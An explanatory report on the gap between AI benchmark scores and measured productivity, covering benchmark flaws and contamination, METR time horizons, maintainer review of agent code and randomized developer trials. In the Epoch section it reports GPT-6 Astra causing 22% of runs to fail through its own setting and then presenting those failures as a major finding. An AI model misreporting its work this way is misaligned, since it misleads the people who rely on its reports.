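# The gap between AI benchmark scores and measured productivity gains

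## What benchmark scores and time horizons measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Scores have climbed steeply for years, above all in programming. Studies of people at work have found gains from AI that are often smaller than the scores would suggest, uneven, or hard to measure. In the best-known case, a 2025 trial by the evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with early 2025 AI tools than without them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer tools do seem to speed developers up. How much of a rise in benchmark scores should show up at work is still disputed.

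Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. Productivity is output per hour of work, whereas a benchmark records whether a system can finish a task, and a timed study records how fast a person finishes one with help. If a programmer writes code for 10 hours of a 40-hour week and an AI tool halves that time, the same output takes 35 hours. Productivity rises by about 14%, although the tool doubled the speed of coding. The rest of the gap depends on what the scores measure.

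### SWE-bench Verified

The main programming benchmarks now test agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. From August 2024 until early 2026, the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which is built from ordinary open-source work. In that work, someone reports a bug by opening an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a programmer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, can then merge it into the project.

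The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took resolved issues of this kind from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. This automatic scoring is cheap, and two laboratories that run it on the same change should get the same result.

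The tests come from the human programmer's pull request, and a test that fits one person's solution may reject another's. OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. It hired engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as the "Verified" set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI abandoned that set too in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one.

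They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Still, the 82 faulty problems are about a sixth of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those would score roughly 84%, not far above the record at the time.

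Faults of this sort lower scores, while contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises them. The 12 projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had thought almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three leading models from different companies for leaked material, with up to 15 turns of conversation per problem. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced such material, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code.

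If a test demands a name that nobody could guess, a model is most likely to pass if it has memorized the name from a leaked answer. OpenAI concluded that an extra point near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill. It advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found leaks to be rarer and less severe. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

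Tests can also be too lenient. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing solutions from recent agents.

### How much leaked questions inflate a score

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had partly memorized GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Human writers at the data company Scale AI produced a new version of the set, called GSM1k, with 1,205 problems. They used no language models, and the company kept the problems private. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both sets, so a lower score on GSM1k would suggest that the model had partly memorized GSM8k, a failing known as overfitting.

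The comparison depends on how closely the two sets match, so the team tested it. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people, given fifteen minutes on each set, solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models available at the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorization. But even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, and it still solved more than half of the new problems.

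All of these models are now outdated, and GSM8k was already saturated, with the best systems scoring above 95%. The result still indicates the size of the leakage effect, which added a few points, mostly to weaker models' scores. That is far too little to explain the gap between benchmark scores and productivity gains. Leakage could add more on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where remembering one name can turn a fail into a pass.

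### Paid work as a test

One remedy is to use tasks that somebody paid for. OpenAI did this in 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a set of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with total fees of more than $1 million. An agent's score is the total fee, in dollars, for the jobs where its work passes. The programming jobs use end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a user would and do not depend on the names of internal functions. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that the leading models of early 2025 failed most of the tasks.

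SWE-Lancer resolves the complaint that benchmark tasks are artificial, but it still relies on automatic scoring. Somebody has to specify in advance what a program should check, whereas a client can ask for changes or dislike the result for a reason that no test covers. (The Remote Labor Index, a later benchmark of freelance projects, uses human judges.) OpenAI also found no correlation between a job's fee and AI success, which is odd because the fee should be a fair proxy for the hours a job takes, and longer jobs should be harder for AI. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed this out in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026) and admitted to still not knowing why.

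### How METR computes a time horizon

A score of 80% on one benchmark cannot be compared with a score of 40% on another, and neither figure has a meaning outside its own test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI in units of human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This is METR's best-known measure, and it relies on the link between a task's length and its difficulty.

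To calculate time horizons, METR first measured how long tasks take people. It assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from three-second choices, such as picking out the shell script among four files, to programming jobs of eight hours or more. One task in between, a data-conversion script, takes 56 minutes. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, and estimated the length where it had no usable attempt. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every try as a success or a failure.

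With those results METR fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

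Most employers would not accept a model that succeeds only half the time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a ratio of five, the curve predicts 80% success on twelve-minute tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks. In practice, success rates differ among tasks of similar length. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

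In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured several models. The first four rows below show those results. The last row is an estimate from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) for a model released soon afterwards.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
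| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The intervals widen at the bottom because the suite was running out of hard tasks. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR posted a notice that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, so it built new ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-hour estimate from March 2025 and the 27-hour estimate from November 2026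 come from different sets of tasks, so the exact ratio between them is unreliable, but the change of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days on the enlarged suite and 165 days on the old one, a difference it attributes largely to the mix of tasks. In the January note for METR, Kwa wrote of having no real idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

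An outside reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Data on human times are scarcest for the long tasks, where they now matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged suite.

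Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

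Probably the most important caveat for productivity is that the people METR timed did not know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave five real issues from METR's own software to both its maintainers and outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the difference between contractors and maintainers held generally, a one-hour horizon would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the project well. Five issues is a very small sample, but such a difference would partly explain how models with a one-hour horizon could fail to help expert developers on their own code.

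### Clean tasks and messy work

METR uses "messiness" to mean the features of real work that clean test tasks lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, including whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether some resource is limited, and whether a single mistake has serious consequences. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both, and the team saw no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

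If that second finding holds for work in general, AI performance on messy work trails performance on clean tests by a roughly constant delay, and the benefits are on their way. If progress on messy work is slower, the gap between the tests and the workplace widens every year. The evidence for the finding is limited, because even the messier tasks in the comparison were fairly clean: all were scored automatically, and none involved working with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work it would take to automate a software engineer's job.

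One reason to expect a gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance is that developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so, as Kwa pointed out in the note for METR, it is hard to build a gradable test that does not overstate real-world performance at least somewhat. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it also warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

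METR's November 2026 update included harder-to-check tasks of this kind. On coding and optimization, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested. On work that calls for judgment, models are improving but still behind. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Two exercises don't establish a trend, but they show that models can have a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks and still do poorly on a task that many researchers would consider part of the job.

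Critics think the chart misleads for this reason. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tests select for clear-cut tasks. Naam also compares projections from the chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the projected horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

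The comparison is weak because Naam's projected horizons are extrapolations from a different index of AI capability, and METR did not measure them. Some of the multiple might also come from differences in who was timed. If the companies' figures reflect how long a task takes their own staff, who know the code, then METR's contractor ratio would alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. The slower growth is the more serious challenge because it concerns the pace, the one thing METR is confident about, but the record covers only four months at one company.

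METR concedes much of what the critics say about its tasks. On its own page, it describes them as much cleaner than real paid work and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In the January note, Kwa defends the narrower claim that the method gives a sound estimate of how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. Kwa is as cautious as the critics about drawing conclusions about productivity from that estimate. Some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that can be automated, since an agent that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate a speed-up from a horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the output, checking it and doing the rest by hand.

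## How AI agents' work fares when people judge it

Work can pass a set of tests and still not be usable to a software project or a paying client. In holistic scoring, a person reviews the finished work and decides whether it is usable as it stands. This is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree with one another, so there are far fewer results than for automatic scoring. METR has twice scored the same code both ways, and both times it did much worse with human reviewers than on the tests.

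### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, on 18 issues from the trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers by 19%. Fifteen issues came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests that the human programmers had written.

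Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then went through 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and asked whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15. The reviewers looked for five types of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
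| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. Apart from problems with the core function, code that passed the tests had about as many as code that failed. Only four pull requests passed, though, so each one shifts that group's percentages by 25 points. One task shows how code can pass the tests and still have problems. The stdlib-js project wanted a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The human author wrote 26 tests for it, nearly all of which compare the function's output with the right answer. An agent can pass all 26 without writing any documentation or tests of its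 own.

The tasks were not unusually hard for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so one would expect it to pass the tests on roughly half of tasks averaging 78 minutes, or a little less. It did about as well as that, but produced nothing that the projects could merge.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The tasks took people 78 minutes from scratch, so a developer who hands one to an agent and repairs the result saves time only if writing the prompt, waiting and reviewing the code take less than 36 minutes in total. Those steps could easily take that long. They would have to take about 51 minutes for the developer to need 19% longer than doing the task from scratch.

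The repair times are rough estimates that METR's staff made by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, without asking the maintainers. METR calls the estimates subjective and highly variable. The choice of projects also matters, because both are large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and style that a small internal tool would not need. METR also used a basic agent with little tuning, and thought that prompts written for each project might have narrowed the gap.

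### What maintainers would accept

The 2025 reviewers worked for METR and knew that an AI had written the code. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests by five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They could accept it or request changes, as in their normal work.

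Maintainers can reject good human code too, so METR measured how often they did. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

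On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after adjusting for their strictness, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some over style or project conventions, but others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

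METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this, because it found tests that reject correct solutions. If such tests were common in METR's sample, the true gap would be smaller. However, METR had maintainers review 31 of the failed changes, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results.

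Half is still much better than none out of 15. The models were mostly newer, but the tasks were also much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four 2025 pull requests that passed.

Whether the gap is closing matters more for the future than its size in 2025, but the evidence on this is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so models can get better at things the tests don't measure.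 The study doesn't cover the models of 2026.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. It therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. However, somebody has to write the feedback, and a productivity study has to include the time that takes.

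### Freelance projects

Code is unusual in having tests. For a logo or an animated advertisement, human judgment is the obvious way to score. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI's research arm. It gives agents freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, audio, video and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its deliverable with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

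When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise up to July came from a better set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5.

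A rough calculation gives an idea of what these rates are worth to a client. Suppose the client lets the agent try first and, if the result is no good, throws it away and pays a person to do the whole job. This saves time on average only if

p × H > c

where p is the automation rate, H is the number of hours the job takes a person, and c is the time spent briefing the agent and checking its work. For a 40-hour project, a rate of 2.5% allows one hour for briefing and checking. At 15.8% the limit is a little over six hours, and at 41.3% it is about sixteen and a half. So an agent can be worth trying long before it succeeds most of the time, provided that checking is cheap. A client who can repair a failed attempt, or who knows which projects suit AI, would do better than this.

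Checking an AI agent's work sometimes takes effort. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the model in the right software to notice.

The Center for AI Safety found that its AI judge also overrated the work of new models. The judge is an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center set the judge's threshold so that its results matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. When tested on two new models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so a judge of this kind can show which model is better. But someone who took its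 scores at face value would have expected two or three times as much usable work as there was.

The index also shows that a long time horizon in software is a poor guide to which other jobs AI can do. In the freelance projects, success did not fall on projects that took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

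### Office work

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark from September 2025, gave much more favorable results than the 2.5% from the Remote Labor Index at about the same time. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks from their own work, such as a report to a police chief on buying new duty rifles. Other experts compared an AI's deliverable with a person's, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's as better, as good or worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year, and that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. In software development, graders usually preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to the human's.

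The GDPval result appeared a month after METR found nothing mergeable in 15 attempts. The two tests used different models and different kinds of tasks. A GDPval prompt includes the requirements and reference files, and the output stands alone. A change to stdlib-js has to fit into millions of lines of existing code and follow conventions that the issue does not state. Transformer notes that models did less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client wants. People spend much of their time at work finding out what the task is, and GDPval doesn't test this because its prompts already define the task.

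OpenAI published GDPval results for earlier models, but it reported none for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

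The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Such a report could meet many of the requirements on a checklist and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

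Epoch now uses AI to partly automate one of the jobs, making a simple chart. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. That was sensible, but it means the average score covers only work that models cannot yet do, and so understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on tasks from Epoch's own work, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. An employer choosing between the two by their index scores would have had no reason to expect a difference. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on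 any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The tasks are few and come from one small organization, so another employer might find a different gap or even a different order.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In all of these studies, the researchers assigned the tasks. Hua wanted to know whether a higher-scoring model helps people finish more of the work they choose for themselves, and a US export control directive made a test possible. The directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days starting on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

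Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the ban. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to subtract changes that affected everyone at the time. The share of pull requests that projects merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

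This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged. Going from 69.2% to 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro removes about a third of the failures. The same proportional reduction in the 7.3% of pull requests that went unmerged would have raised the merge rate by only about 2.6 points. Hua's estimate for pull requests that actually used Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The suspension data are thus compatible both with no benefit and with one as large as the benchmark would suggest.

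A merge is also a poor sign of quality in this sample. Hua checked 2,019 of the pull requests and found that developers had merged 95% of their own, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. These developers were deciding when their own work was done, whereas METR's maintainers were judging a stranger's work. The merge rate is the same whether a developer merges the agent's first draft or spends an hour fixing its mistakes first, so it would not show whether Fable 5 saved its users that hour.

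Hua found that only about 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour, so this share had room to rise, but it did not change when Fable 5 was available. Hua also compared the same 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), so any improvement was probably very small. The upgrades are the better evidence for Hua's conclusion, although the developers chose when to switch, and a fault in Anthropic's coding tool lowered quality around one of the releases. Developers who switched also merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so it includes a 10% rise in output, which most employers would welcome.

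Hua thinks this is because developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. The pull requests looked much the same after an upgrade, with descriptions of similar length and no more new features than before. If so, a more capable model will make little difference until people give it harder problems, and they may take much longer than a week to start doing that. Hua concedes that merge counts cannot measure time saved and that measuring it would require a randomized trial.

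## Randomized experiments on people working with AI

Developers who choose to use AI may already be faster than others, and they may save it for tasks that suit it. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning AI help to people or tasks at random. With enough people and tasks, a difference in working time between the groups should come from the AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. METR recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 contributions to it. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new work. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

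Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not choose an easier one to suit the tools. The forecasts also gave METR a measure of difficulty that the coin flip could not affect.

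On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

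| Time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (confidence interval 102 to 139) |

The raw averages show a larger slowdown, of 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for that.

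### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled the screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analyzed 84 hours of usable video, covering 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, which is about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task.

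The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting all the code and solving it by hand. This fits METR's later finding that none of the agent code it reviewed from two of these projects was ready to merge.

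Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI, so they kept using it where it didn't help. They knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer gave the example of a line that has to stay because an odd case requires it for compatibility with older versions, which is hard to explain in a prompt.

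Some of the evidence on familiarity comes from comparing tasks. AI slowed developers more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and less on tasks where they needed documentation. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow, thought that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

METR found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Only 3 of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when the rules forbade it. Developers mostly used leading models, and the slowdown remained when METR changed the time measure or the statistical method. Tasks that developers dropped didn't seem to explain the slowdown either.

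The other ten explanations remain open. One is that AI makes people do more than the task requires. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the AI tasks. If the extra code was useful, some of the lost time produced something of value, but the code could also have been padding. Developers who said that AI had enlarged their tasks slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. METR warns against relying on any one of these comparisons because the subgroups are small.

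### Sixteen developers and an unfamiliar tool

The trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, which is a serious limitation because a different 16 might have responded differently to AI. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the probability that AI slows down such developers on average is between 66% and 79%, and repeat trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The range is so wide largely because of the borrowed assumption, but the 19% slowdown clearly can't be assumed to hold for other teams. METR replies that it never claimed the developers or projects were typical of software work, and that the slowdown holds up across different ways of analyzing the data.

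Another objection is that the developers had too little practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR gave them just basic training. But those with previous experience slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. METR accepts that much more practice might have changed the result.

METR largely agrees with critics that AI is least likely to help experts working on their own code. It says the findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial is therefore good evidence about early-2025 tools in one demanding setting, but weak evidence about programmers in general.

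### Why people misjudge their own speed

The more general finding may be that the developers did not notice the slowdown. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI tasks and 0.59 for the other tasks. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds.

A developer normally does a task only once, so judging the effect of AI means comparing the time it took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. People may judge time partly by effort. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and half an hour of reading and correcting code may feel shorter than half an hour of writing it. The trial did not test this explanation.

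Physicians have also misjudged how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes. While 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, those who perceived a saving were no more likely to have one. People can also underestimate their savings. In an experiment with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, programmers guessed that they were about 35% more productive, but their working time had fallen by 56%. People in both programming studies reported a moderate gain, although one group had lost time and the other had saved more than half. Surveys of time saved rely on similar guesses.

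### The repeat in late 2025

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and covered over 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

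METR said the data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

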